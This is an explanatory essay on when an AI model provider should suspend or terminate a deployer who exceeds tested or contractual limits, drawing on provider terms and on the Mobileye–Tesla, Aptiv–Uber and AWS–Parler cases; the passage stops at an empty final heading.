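# When should a model provider cut off a deployer who exceeds the safe envelope?

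## What a model provider can see, forbid and switch off

A provider is a company that trains a large AI model and sells access to it. A deployer is a company or agency that builds the model into an operation or a product, such as a coding tool, a tutor, a customer-service assistant, or software for hospitals or armies. The end user is whoever uses the finished product, usually without a contract with the provider and often without knowing which model it uses. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini, are all providers.

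A deployer may use the model in a way that the provider never tested or that the contract forbids. The provider can then warn the deployer, withhold part of the service or stop supplying it. Waiting can leave end users exposed to a dangerous product, but stopping can take away something that blameless people rely on. The provider has to know about these harms to weigh them, yet it sees only part of the product, and its own contracts define what it can do.

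### From provider to end user

Most deployers never have a copy of the model. Their software sends text to an application programming interface (API), and a server running the model sends back a reply. Each reply requires a new request from an identifiable account, so the provider can cut off access at any moment by refusing that account's requests, which disables any product that has no other model to use.

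Deployers often get large models through a cloud company or reseller, and the provider's rules still apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers, as well as the end users of products that include Claude. Anthropic (2024) wrote separate terms for customers of Vertex, Google's cloud platform for AI, and held them to Anthropic's own list of supported countries. Carahsoft, which resells software to US government agencies, includes OpenAI's standard agreement in its catalogue.

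Resale can still limit what the provider sees, since the intermediary knows the customer and the provider may know little beyond the intermediary. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for an ordinary application that uses one. A deployer can also lose the model through no fault of its own, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the company to suspend its customers when a vendor it depends on cuts it off.

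None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a deployer with a copy can run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes. The provider receives no requests and has no account to close. It can withdraw the licence, sue, publish a warning or withhold the next model, but the deployer can still run its copy. Closed software poses a smaller version of this problem once it leaves the provider's servers. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers who install software on their own systems to connect to OpenAI's services to permanently delete every copy at termination. OpenAI can turn off the service, but it has to rely on the customer to delete the software.

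### Two envelopes

Engineers speak of an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they have shown a machine to work safely. For an AI model the phrase "safe envelope" covers two boundaries that do not coincide. The tested envelope is the set of uses and conditions for which the provider has evidence that the model is safe enough. The contractual envelope is the set of uses that the provider's terms and usage policy allow. (A usage policy is the provider's published list of rules on what customers may do with the model; the contract makes it binding.)

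The evidence behind the tested envelope comes from the kinds of work Anthropic lists among its voluntary commitments: regular evaluations, threat models drawn up with outside experts, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. This work examines the model and can't cover every product that somebody might later build around it, each with its own instructions, data and users.

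Suppose a company sells an app that answers farmers' questions about pesticides. The provider has tested the model on chemical safety in English, in conversations of a few dozen messages. The company then launches the app in Amharic and lets a single conversation run for a whole growing season. No rule in the contract forbids either change, but both take the app outside the tested envelope, so nobody knows whether the model still gives the right warnings late in a long Amharic conversation. If the company had instead kept to English and short conversations but deleted the notice that an AI is answering, it would have broken a standard term of supply without making the pesticide advice any worse.

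A provider's enforcement rights mostly cover breaches of the contractual envelope. Anthropic may suspend a customer over a risk to its services or an attack on them, over a breach of the law, the usage policy or the contract's restrictions on use, or because supplying the service has become unlawful or materially more expensive. Danger to end users is not a separate ground, and the same terms make the deployer responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit the deployer's purpose. Anthropic's clearest options against the Amharic app are slow. It may end the contract for convenience with 30 days' notice, or it may change its rules, which generally takes 30 days to bind existing customers.

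OpenAI's usage policies give it more discretion, allowing it to withhold access wherever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". OpenAI also requires deployers to keep themselves and their end users within the API's documentation, which makes part of the tested envelope a contractual obligation. A deployer who goes ahead with a use that the documentation rules out is in breach.

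### What deployers promise

Anthropic revised its usage policy, effective 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the revision follows a year in which Claude took on longer and more independent work, and that most of the changes clarify older rules. The policy opens with bans that apply to every customer, including bans on weapons development, malware, child sexual abuse material, networks of fake accounts, and tracking people without their consent. OpenAI's list overlaps heavily and adds a few items, such as real-money gambling.

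The bans can differ from one deployer to the next. Anthropic may write contracts for certain government customers that adjust the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to specific partners and requires its own review and approval for any national-security, intelligence or law-enforcement use. An outsider who reads only the published policy may therefore misjudge whether a product is in breach.

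Anthropic permits some uses, which it calls high-risk, only under extra conditions. They fall into eleven areas, including medical treatment, credit, hiring and immigration status, where a recommendation can affect somebody's health, money, legal position or livelihood. The deployer must have a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation review it before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it, and must make sure the affected person knows that AI produced it. Some decisions wholly in that person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, can go ahead without the review where the law permits.

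OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in a dozen sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, migration and the safety components of products. It also forbids tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

The 2026 revision added rules for models that control physical equipment without a human approving each action. A qualified individual must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and limits on things like speed, force or dose must work independently of the model. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. If a deployer meets this last requirement, Anthropic could cut off access to the model without causing an accident. The policy has no similar requirement for software that only talks, so a counselling app could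 follow every rule and still stop responding in the middle of a conversation.

Both companies hold the deployer responsible for whatever happens under its account, and both contracts cap most damages at twelve months' fees.

### What the traffic shows

OpenAI's early rules for developers included an "App Review" of the products they built. According to the changelog in its usage policies, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to wait for approval after submitting an application in October 2022. Two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register applications at all, and turned to "a combination of automated and manual methods" for monitoring. OpenAI now requires intermediaries and national-security customers to get approval, which restores a little of the older system for a small part of the market.

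A provider that monitors its traffic can see the model's replies and, typically, the end user's words and the deployer's standing instructions to the model. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text automatically, can flag an exchange or block it on the spot. Anthropic runs such safeguards in real time and says that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Where the provider keeps logs, its staff can look for patterns over days or weeks. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 allowed it to use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Monitoring suits some kinds of misuse very well. Anthropic reports finding state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, which consist largely of text.

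The provider can't see the deployer's side of the API, which includes the screen the end user sees, the advertising that brought them there, and any filter or second model that changes the reply on the way. Most of the safeguards for high-risk uses are on that side too. For example, a provider can see that its model wrote a diagnosis, but it can't see whether a doctor read it before the patient did.

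Age is particularly hard for a provider to check. Anthropic imposes extra guidelines on products that serve minors, and OpenAI forbids exposing minors to age-inappropriate content, but a child's message arrives through the deployer's account like any other. Anthropic added age and identity checks to its privacy policy in July 2026, but according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users*, the change applies to consumer accounts and not to the developer platform. The provider can guess users' ages from what they write, but only the deployer can ask them.

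Some business customers also arrange for zero retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of a request after processing it. Automatic checks can still act on the request during processing, but the provider can't reconstruct the exchange afterwards and has little evidence of harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

A provider that cannot see how a deployer uses its model can ask. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with its reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. This is weaker than an audit because it gives Anthropic no express right to inspect the product or test it on the deployer's premises, but refusing a reasonable request is a breach and so a ground for suspension. The audit reports in OpenAI's 2025 agreement cover OpenAI's own security, and customers may ask once a year to see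 the independent auditor's findings. If a deployer's product is on public sale, the provider can more simply buy it and try it.

### From a question to a cut-off

Between tolerating a breach and ending a contract lie several intermediate steps. In rough order of severity, a provider can:

1. Ask the deployer to explain what the product does and who uses it.
2. Warn the deployer. Anthropic's earlier policy began with throttling; ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that the November 2026 version added "warn" and "limit" to the list.
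3. Block particular outputs while the account stays open.
4. Have an offending end user removed. OpenAI's 2025 agreement let it ask the deployer to close the end user's account, and close it itself if the deployer did not act promptly.
5. Throttle the account, which means capping how fast it can send requests, or impose a restriction: continued supply with some features, accounts or newer models withheld.
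6. Suspend the service, a stop that the provider can lift once the deployer meets its conditions.
7. Terminate the contract, at once or after notice.

A cut-off is a suspension or termination that leaves the deployer's product without the model. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets Google suspend or end a customer's access to its generative AI services for a breach of its policies, or even close the customer's entire Google account for severe or repeated breaches. For a small firm that keeps its mail and files there, losing the account could be worse than losing the model.

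Under its contracts, Anthropic can usually suspend a deployer much faster than it can terminate the contract. To terminate for a material breach, it must give 30 days' notice with details of the breach, and the contract continues if the deployer fixes the breach in that time. It may terminate immediately only if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from supplying the service. It may suspend the deployer immediately if it reasonably believes that the deployer or one of its end users is breaking the rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but not in advance, and it accepts no liability for the deployer's resulting losses.

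The usage policy is looser still. It lets Anthropic act on suspicion that a customer "may have violated" the rules, and it lists termination among the possible responses. A deployer who reads both documents can't rule out termination on suspicion alone, although the 30-day clause suggests that suspicion isn't enough.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement was similar but set out more procedure for suspension. OpenAI agreed to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer beforehand, unless it reasonably needed to act without notice. It would try to keep a suspension narrow in a security emergency, and to restore access promptly once it had verified the fix. The termination clause let OpenAI end the agreement only if the customer left a material breach uncured for 30 days or ceased business, not for convenience. A new version replaced this agreement on 1 January 2026. A machine-written summary by ConductAtlas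 lists three grounds for suspension in the new version: a legal requirement, a breach of the agreement or policies, and the need to prevent harm.

A provider that needs to act quickly will therefore suspend the deployer. Neither company's terms limit how long a suspension can last, so one that is never lifted can have the same effect as a termination, but without the 30 days the deployer would have had to fix the problem.

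Deployers can contest the decision, but the process is slow by comparison. OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has enforced a policy by mistake, but sets no deadline for its answer. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the two sides first try to settle a dispute informally, and after 45 days either may go to arbitration, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for the rest. A start-up whose only product has stopped working may not survive that wait, though either side may ask a court for an order in the meantime.

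Outsiders cannot easily judge how often deployers lose access. Online platforms commonly publish the total number of accounts they have banned, but this does not show how many belonged to deployers unless the company separates business customers from individuals. The API account behind an app with a million end users counts the same as one person's chatbot login.

Contracts also govern what a provider may tell the public. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, neither OpenAI nor the customer could make any public statement about their relationship without the other's written permission. After a suspension or termination, however, OpenAI could share information about abusive content where the law required it or where this was reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. The publicity clause in Anthropic's terms contains no such ban, but Anthropic must treat the customer's inputs and outputs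 as confidential. Anthropic could probably announce that it had stopped supplying a company, but it could not freely publish the conversations that led it to do so.

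## Mobileye and Tesla: a parts supplier leaves and says why

In July 2016 Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes vision chips for cars, announced that it would not supply Tesla with its next generations of chips. Seven weeks later Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, blamed the split on Tesla's approach to safety. Mobileye was the provider, Tesla was the deployer, and the drivers were the end users.

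### The chip and the crash

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. The system held a set speed, braked for slower traffic and kept the car in its lane, while the driver had to watch the road and stay ready to take over. Korosec (2016), in *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*, called Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip a critical component. The chip analysed images to find lanes and other vehicles, and Autopilot also used radar, ultrasonic sensors and GPS. Tesla said in December 2015 that it had developed the system in-house and was not repackaging one vendor's technology (Korosec, 2015).

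EyeQ3 classified vehicles using a large dataset of images taken from behind. That suited automatic emergency braking, which carmakers had designed to keep a car from hitting the one in front. The side of a trailer would not have counted as a "true" target in that dataset, according to *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The radar had a similar limit, and the car would brake automatically only if the camera and radar agreed.

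On 7 May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on and the speed set to 74 mph. A truck coming the other way turned left across his path. Neither Brown nor the car braked, the car went under the trailer, and Brown died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the trip from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. It had detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, with one gap of almost six minutes between detections. The car displayed seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime, but it never sounded the second, louder chime. The NTSB concluded that the crash was caused by the truck driver's failure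 to yield and Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage from driving for so long.

### July: an exit without an explanation

Tesla disclosed the crash in late June. On 1 July, Mobileye's communications chief said that current emergency braking systems were designed for rear-end collisions and would not respond to a vehicle crossing from the side (ITPro, *Tesla Autopilot supplier Mobileye cuts ties with electric car maker*, 2016). Tesla replied the same day that since January Autopilot had braked for anything that interrupted the ground in the car's path, if radar confirmed it.

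Mobileye and Tesla were now publicly contradicting each other about what the same car could do. NHTSA's track tests largely supported Mobileye's account. Neither a 2015 Model S nor a comparable Mercedes responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path, and no company that NHTSA surveyed said it had designed its brakes for that situation.

On 26 July Shashua told analysts that Mobileye's work with Tesla would not extend beyond EyeQ3. Mobileye would keep supporting Autopilot in the meantime, including a significant upgrade to crash avoidance and steering. Globes (2016) quoted him as saying shipments of the chip would continue for the near future, "and maybe for the longer future". This was a restriction rather than a cut-off, because Mobileye withheld its newer technology but kept supplying the part Tesla already used.

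Shashua came close to giving a reason when he said that more advanced automation needed an extremely high level of safety and that Mobileye's reputation was at stake. In remarks quoted by The Drive, he said that a partner had to be involved in every aspect of how its technology was used, and should not merely supply it while "not being in control of how it is being used". But he did not mention the crash or accuse Tesla of anything. Several analysts pressed for details and got none, and Consumer Reports found that Mobileye would not say which company had ended the agreement. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that he had expected the split and that supporting hundreds of other carmakers' models was slowing Mobileye down.

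### September: two accounts of the break

On 14 September Shashua told Reuters that Mobileye had broken with Tesla because the carmaker was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". In the interview, which Fortune published as *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016), he said that Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that could not safely handle every crash situation. He also objected that Tesla boasted of the system's abilities while cautioning drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

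Tesla replied the next day with a commercial explanation. It said that it had been developing its own vision system for some time, and that Mobileye had found out and tried to make it stop. Electrek's *Tesla responds to Mobileye's comments on Autopilot* printed the full statement, which lists four demands that Tesla said Mobileye had made in late July in exchange for continuing to supply the existing hardware:

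- a retroactive price increase;
- "extremely unfavorable" terms of sale;
- a ban on using data from the cars' cameras for anything except developing Mobileye's products;
- a commitment to collaborate on Tesla's vision system and to buy future vision processing from Mobileye until at least "level 4", the stage at which a car can drive itself without human help under set conditions.

Tesla said that after it refused to cancel its own system, Mobileye withdrew from future hardware and implied that safety was the reason.

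Mobileye issued a second statement on 16 September, which Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016) reproduced. Mobileye said it had objected privately as early as May 2015, when its chairman told Musk of his concerns about hands-free driving. It believed Tesla should not allow hands-free driving without "substantial technological restrictions". According to Mobileye, Musk then confirmed at a meeting that Autopilot would be "hands on", but Tesla launched it with a hands-free mode. Mobileye said it became convinced that the relationship could not continue only after the Florida crash, when Tesla blamed the camera and later the radar.

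### Testing the accounts

Mobileye is the only source for the May 2015 warnings. Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling 'Hands-Free' Driving* (2016) reported that Reuters could not confirm that the conversations took place. Mobileye declined to supply further evidence, but it repeated the claim in a securities filing, where a false statement can bring legal penalties, so the claim deserves more weight than a remark to a journalist.

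Evidence from the day of the July earnings call partly supports both companies. Shashua talked about safety and control over use on the call, seven weeks before Tesla accused Mobileye of using safety as a pretext, so he did not invent the concern in September. But the same day, an unnamed source inside Tesla told Korosec that the company already planned to replace Mobileye's software with its own.

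In its second statement, Mobileye called Tesla's allegations incorrect but acknowledged knowing of a small vision team at Tesla. It did not address the four demands, as Electrek noted at the time. Mobileye also said it had made "substantial efforts" to gain more control over the project, and had left when the two companies could not agree on changes to their relationship. The four demands Tesla listed may well be a hostile description of those changes. Requiring Tesla to work with Mobileye until level 4 could have been a safety measure, a way of locking in a customer, or both. A retroactive price increase, if Mobileye did ask for one, is hard to explain as a safety measure.

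The timing also suggests that safety was not Mobileye's only motive. By its own account, Mobileye knew in late 2015 that Tesla had gone back on Musk's assurance, yet it stayed for another nine months. The income it would lose by leaving explains little of that delay, since Mobileye's finance chief put Tesla at only 2% of revenue. Concern for its reputation fits the dates better. Mobileye sold collision-detection systems to 27 carmakers, and Shashua told Reuters that staying associated with Tesla would hurt both his company and the industry.

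A supplier with mixed motives can still be right about the danger, and the NTSB's report supports Mobileye on that point. The board concluded that the way Autopilot monitored the driver's hands did not effectively keep the driver engaged. It added that any check for hands was a poor test because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

NHTSA had reached a milder conclusion eight months earlier. It identified no defect in the same cars and judged that Tesla had anticipated driver misuse and dealt with it adequately, though it noted that closing the case did not mean no defect existed. NHTSA was looking for a safety defect, and by then Tesla had tightened its warnings, while the NTSB was explaining a death that had occurred under the old ones. Neither agency was deciding who should pay. A jury considered that question in the Benavides case, which involved a different crash,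 and returned a verdict against Tesla.

### A complaint about the tested envelope

Mobileye complained that Tesla had broken an assurance. It did not claim a breach of contract, and the dispute did not involve a usage policy for the chip. Its objection concerned the tested envelope. Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic, so its safety depended on the driver watching the road and braking for whatever it missed. Hands-free driving made drivers less likely to do this, though the chip itself was unchanged. NHTSA found no incident in which the systems had failed to perform as designed, but users were no longer supervising them as the design required.

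The envelope was also hard to define. Carmakers call it the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. Tesla's manual described Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, as intended for highways that vehicles enter and leave by ramps, where crossing traffic is rare. The highway near Williston had ordinary junctions, so the NTSB concluded that Brown had used Autopilot on a road it was not intended for. Yet Tesla's software classed that highway as a "preferred" road and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph on it. Tesla also told NHTSA that it had designed Autosteer for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, and the crash site had a divider.

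Hands-free driving had the same problem. The manual told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, but above 45 mph the software waited one to five minutes before its first warning, and below that speed it usually gave none. Tesla had built a product that tolerated breaches of its own usage rule, so a provider that had read only the manual would have greatly overestimated how strictly the product enforced it.

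The NTSB recommended that manufacturers build the limits into the system. Tesla could have done this, since its cars already used GPS and road data to identify the type of road.

### Sixteen months between objection and explanation

Sixteen months passed between Mobileye's first private objection and its public one. The silence mattered most from October 2015 to May 2016, when Tesla owners were using Autopilot and nobody outside the two companies knew that the supplier of its vision chip considered hands-free use unsafe without stronger restrictions. Videos of hands-free driving appeared on YouTube soon after the launch, and Musk expressed concern about drivers doing "crazy things". Mobileye's account mentions no warning to drivers or regulators during those months.

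An earlier public statement from Mobileye might not have saved Brown. Tesla announced new limits on Autopilot in January 2016, and he still drove with his hands off the wheel. But a warning from the supplier could have been unusually persuasive, because Mobileye knew the chip's limits first-hand. After the crash, Consumer Reports, which had no part in designing the system, called on Tesla to require hands on the wheel. Mobileye says it had been asking for something close to this in private, and it could have made the demand publicly before anyone died.

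Tesla would also have found it harder to present the safety complaint as the grudge of a discarded supplier if Mobileye had given its reason in October 2015, or even when it left in July 2016. But Mobileye had reasons to keep quiet. Suppliers and carmakers rarely criticise each other in public, and its other customers might have worried that it would criticise them next.

### What the exit changed

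NHTSA's investigation covered 43,781 Teslas. Their Mobileye chips stayed in place after the July announcement, and Tesla, not Mobileye, sent out the software updates. In this respect Mobileye was closer to a company that has released its model's weights than to one that serves its model through an API.

Mobileye could have stopped supporting the existing cars, but that might have made them more dangerous. The same camera system was used for automatic emergency braking, which worked whether or not Autopilot was on and avoided the crash in most of NHTSA's rear-end tests. Withdrawing support to discourage hands-free driving would also have held back improvements to a feature that protected careful drivers.

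Tesla itself made the clearest change to the cars already sold. A software update on 23 September 2016 shortened the time before the first warning to two minutes at speeds above 45 mph, or three minutes behind another vehicle. Drivers who triggered three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. Musk said the changes would probably have prevented the death in May.

He announced the update on 11 September, three days before Shashua's interview, so the interview cannot have prompted it. Mobileye's exit in July may have added some pressure, but the death and the federal investigation that opened in June are more likely causes. The update also left much of Mobileye's complaint unaddressed. Drivers could still take their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time, while a United Nations rule for Europe, due to take effect in 2018, required a warning after 15 seconds and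 a controlled shutdown after a minute. The NTSB noted that drivers could also still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

Tesla disputed that there was any extra danger. Musk compared one known death in 130 million miles on Autopilot with one in every 60 million miles for vehicles worldwide, but one death is too few to establish a rate, and the worldwide figure includes every kind of vehicle and road. NHTSA calculated that the rate of crashes that set off an airbag fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. That figure includes miles driven with Autopilot off, so it cannot show whether hands-free driving was safe.

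In later cars Tesla replaced EyeQ3 with its own system, Tesla Vision. This did not change the features that Mobileye had objected to, because Tesla had always decided how long drivers could take their hands off the wheel and where Autopilot would run. After a later fatal crash involving a Tesla SUV, the NTSB again listed driver engagement monitoring and the operational design domain among the safety issues, along with insufficient federal oversight. By leaving, Mobileye protected its reputation and stopped contributing to a product it distrusted. It also gave up whatever influence it had over the next version, and there is no evidence that its exit made anyone safer.

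### Aptiv, Volvo and Uber

Another car-parts supplier, Aptiv, spoke out much sooner. On 18 March 2018 a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Aptiv had supplied the radar and camera for the Volvo's standard driver-assistance system, and within ten days of the crash it said publicly that Uber had disabled that system. Transport Topics' *Uber Disabled Volvo's Safety System Before Fatality, Aptiv Says* quotes a spokesman who said Aptiv did not want people to think its technology had failed.

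Mobileye, which supplied Aptiv, also commented on the crash. Carrier Management (2018) reported that Mobileye had tested its own software by playing a video of the crash on a screen. Uber declined to comment, and Volvo said it would wait for the full investigation. Carrier Management also noted that Uber may have been following standard practice, since a developer testing its own driving system may switch off others in the same car.

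Federal investigators supported the main point in a preliminary report in May, described in Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn't Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018). They stated that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact but that its automatic braking was disabled. The report did not determine the cause of the crash.

Like Mobileye, Aptiv was protecting its reputation and spoke only after somebody had died. But it made a narrow factual claim that investigators could check by examining the car. Mobileye's claims about what Musk had promised depended on private conversations, and the NTSB took another year to assess its judgment that Tesla was going too far. Aptiv had supplied parts for Volvo's system, not Uber's, so it had less at stake commercially and no contract with Uber to suspend or end. A public statement was therefore one of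 the few steps it could take.

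## Amazon and Parler, Cloudflare and three websites: ending hosting

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage, can take a customer's entire product offline overnight, whereas Mobileye could not switch off the chips in Teslas already on the road. AWS did this to Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, on 10 January 2021. AWS was the provider, Parler was the deployer, and the people posting on Parler were the end users.

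Parler sued the next morning and asked for an order restoring the service, but Judge Barbara Rothstein refused. Her decision, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), depended on the kinds of clause that AI companies also write: a usage policy, a right to suspend and a 30-day period for fixing breaches. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attack, has ended service to three notorious sites, though its executives have explained why they think such a company should almost never do so.

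### Seven weeks of reports

Parler accepted AWS's standard agreement in June 2018, and by January 2021 it claimed 15 million accounts. It told its members that it preferred to keep removals "to the absolute minimum". In *Declaration of Amy Peikoff* (2021), its chief policy officer testified that users reported posts and a panel of trained "jurors" voted on whether to remove them or give the author penalty points.

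AWS acted on complaints from the public rather than searching its customers' sites for bad content. It began receiving complaints about Parler in November 2020. On 17 November it sent Parler examples of violent posts and asked whether they broke Parler's rules and how Parler dealt with them. According to Engadget's *Amazon says it spent months warning Parler about violent posts*, Peikoff replied that she had referred two posts for investigation because they called for killing people. She also said that a post full of racial slurs against Michelle Obama was within Parler's terms, because Parler did not ban hate speech that the First Amendment would protect.

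AWS's acceptable use policy was much broader than Parler's rules, forbidding anything "abusive" or "otherwise objectionable". Parler's jurors could have enforced Parler's rules perfectly and still left the company in breach of its contract with AWS.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) said in its *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021) that it had reported more than 100 further posts to Parler over the next seven weeks. Some called for militias to pick targets or for people to shoot police officers. One proposed assassinating liberal leaders and journalists starting on 20 January, the day of the presidential inauguration. AWS said Parler removed flagged posts late, or only after several reminders.

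Peikoff described a calmer exchange, testifying that AWS sent no specific posts between 19 December and 8 January and that none of its earlier emails called Parler's moderation a breach of contract. On 6 January AWS forwarded a general complaint, and Peikoff offered to discuss it by phone. The next day AWS told her the message was only for her information and that it considered the matter "resolved".

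AWS told the court that it had repeatedly notified Parler that its content violated the agreement. According to Peikoff's evidence, AWS did not warn Parler that its hosting was at risk until the last weekend. Both accounts can be true. AWS had plainly objected to individual posts, but a customer could hear those objections without realising that it might lose its hosting.

### A day's notice

A crowd attacked the US Capitol on 6 January, and two days later Twitter banned President Trump. New users poured into Parler, which went down for about seven hours. Parler was left with roughly 26,000 reported posts that potentially encouraged violence or otherwise broke its terms.

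AWS and Parler spoke on 8 and 9 January. Parler proposed to look for violent posts more actively, mostly with volunteers, but AWS concluded that volunteers could not keep up. On 9 January, AWS gave notice that it would suspend Parler at 11:59 p.m. on 10 January. In the notice, AWS mentioned 98 posts it had reported, complained that many were still up, and called Parler "a very real risk to public safety".

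Parler worked through most of the backlog that weekend. Peikoff testified that only about 1,000 posts remained by the end of 10 January. (She put the pace at close to 1,000 posts an hour, but 25,000 posts in 48 hours is about 520 an hour.) That afternoon she told AWS that Parler would launch a machine-learning filter the same evening to hide suspect posts until a juror cleared them. AWS replied, hours before the deadline, that it was happy to set up a call, but then suspended the service.

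AWS had reason to doubt a filter that nobody had yet tried on live traffic. But it could have tested the filter, since anyone could join Parler and see which posts appeared. AWS also didn't explain in its notice what Parler would have to do to get its service back. Instead, it treated Parler as a departing customer, promising to preserve its data and help it move elsewhere.

The approaching inauguration was a better argument for AWS to act quickly than Parler's record was. AWS had known about Parler's moderation since November, but some of the posts threatened the inauguration, and a 30-day cure period starting on 9 January would have run until 8 February, almost three weeks after the event.

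### How the contract worked

Parler claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to restrain trade, broken the hosting contract, and wrongfully interfered with Parler's business.

Parler based its conspiracy claim on the fact that AWS had not suspended Twitter, where users posted similar things. Rothstein found no evidence that the two companies had acted together. AWS had signed a deal in December to carry Twitter's feed but had not yet begun, so it had nothing of Twitter's to suspend. The interference claim failed largely because the contract claim did. Under Washington state law, a company that exercises its legal rights in good faith does not interfere improperly.

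The contract claim depended on how four provisions fitted together:

1. Section 4.2 required Parler to ensure that its content, and its end users' use of that content, complied with AWS's policies.
2. Section 6 let AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it determined that the customer was in breach.
3. Section 7.2(b)(i) let either side terminate the agreement for a material breach that the other had failed to cure within 30 days of notice.
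4. Section 7.2(b)(ii) let AWS terminate immediately, with no chance to cure, whenever it had the right to suspend under Section 6.

Parler relied on the third provision and said AWS owed it 30 days. Rothstein pointed out that Parler had ignored the fourth. Parler did not deny that posts on its site violated the acceptable use policy, so AWS could suspend its account at once, and the right to suspend also allowed AWS to terminate. AWS insisted it had only suspended the account, but Rothstein said the difference was not material at that stage because the contract allowed either step in the same circumstances.

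On this reading the 30-day period gave Parler almost no protection, because any breach serious enough to start the 30 days would also let AWS end the contract that day. In *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, on Eric Goldman's blog, two lawyers disagreed about whether this was fair. One said the result "felt unfair", though he had no doubt that AWS could suspend Parler. Goldman replied that such terms were standard for web hosts and that Parler had taken a foolish risk by depending on a single supplier.

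Anthropic's commercial terms are more favorable to the customer on this point, because not every ground for suspension is also a ground for termination. A deployer in Parler's position could credibly argue that Anthropic had to give it 30 days before ending the contract, though Anthropic could still suspend it immediately.

Unlike Anthropic's terms, AWS's agreement also allowed it to suspend a customer if an end user's activity posed a security risk to "any third party", even if no one had broken another rule. Rothstein did not need to rely on that provision because the breach was enough.

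A breach of contract will nearly always be enough to let a host cut off a customer. If the host forbids "objectionable" content and holds the customer responsible for its users, every large social network is in breach every day. A deployer with a million end users will be in breach of its AI provider's terms too, because a few of those users will always be doing something the usage policy bans. The contract therefore lets the provider cut off almost any big customer whenever it likes, but doesn't help it decide when it should.

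AWS rarely used this power. Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021), sent to two members of Congress, says that in 2020 AWS handled thousands of abuse reports and acted against content or resources on about 75 accounts, excluding spam, malware and phishing. It also says AWS had not terminated any customer over content since 2017. A company that acts so rarely has to choose its cases, and one commentator on Goldman's blog thought current events and public relations had clearly influenced the choice of Parler.

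### Parler's losses and the public's safety

Parler had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It had to show that it would probably win the case, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of fairness between the two companies favoured it, and that an injunction would serve the public. Failing on the first point was enough to lose the request, but Rothstein considered the others because of the gravity of the case.

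Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction". Rothstein accepted that this kind of harm can be irreparable but made no finding that it was likely. Parler had weakened its case by conceding that money could compensate for much of the damage. Its chief executive, John Matze, had weakened it further by telling users the site would be back within 12 hours, a promise that AWS quoted to the court.

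Rothstein acknowledged that Parler might lose more money than AWS. But she weighed this against AWS's interest in preventing people from using its servers to promote violence, which she thought the attack on the Capitol had shown to be a real danger. When Parler argued that it was already building a better moderation system, she answered that restoring the service before the system was ready would bring back the same kind of posts.

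The judge ruled ten days after Parler sued, before either side had obtained documents from the other, and expressly did not dismiss Parler's claims. She did not decide whether a day's notice was reasonable, whether a milder step would have worked or whether taking Parler offline had made anyone safer. Parler based its public-interest argument on competition and the enforcement of contracts, so her order contains little about the members who had broken no rule and also lost their network.

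Parler did not claim that AWS had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government restriction. AWS invoked Section 230, the federal law that protects online services when they remove objectionable material in good faith, but Rothstein decided the motion without discussing it.

### Five weeks offline

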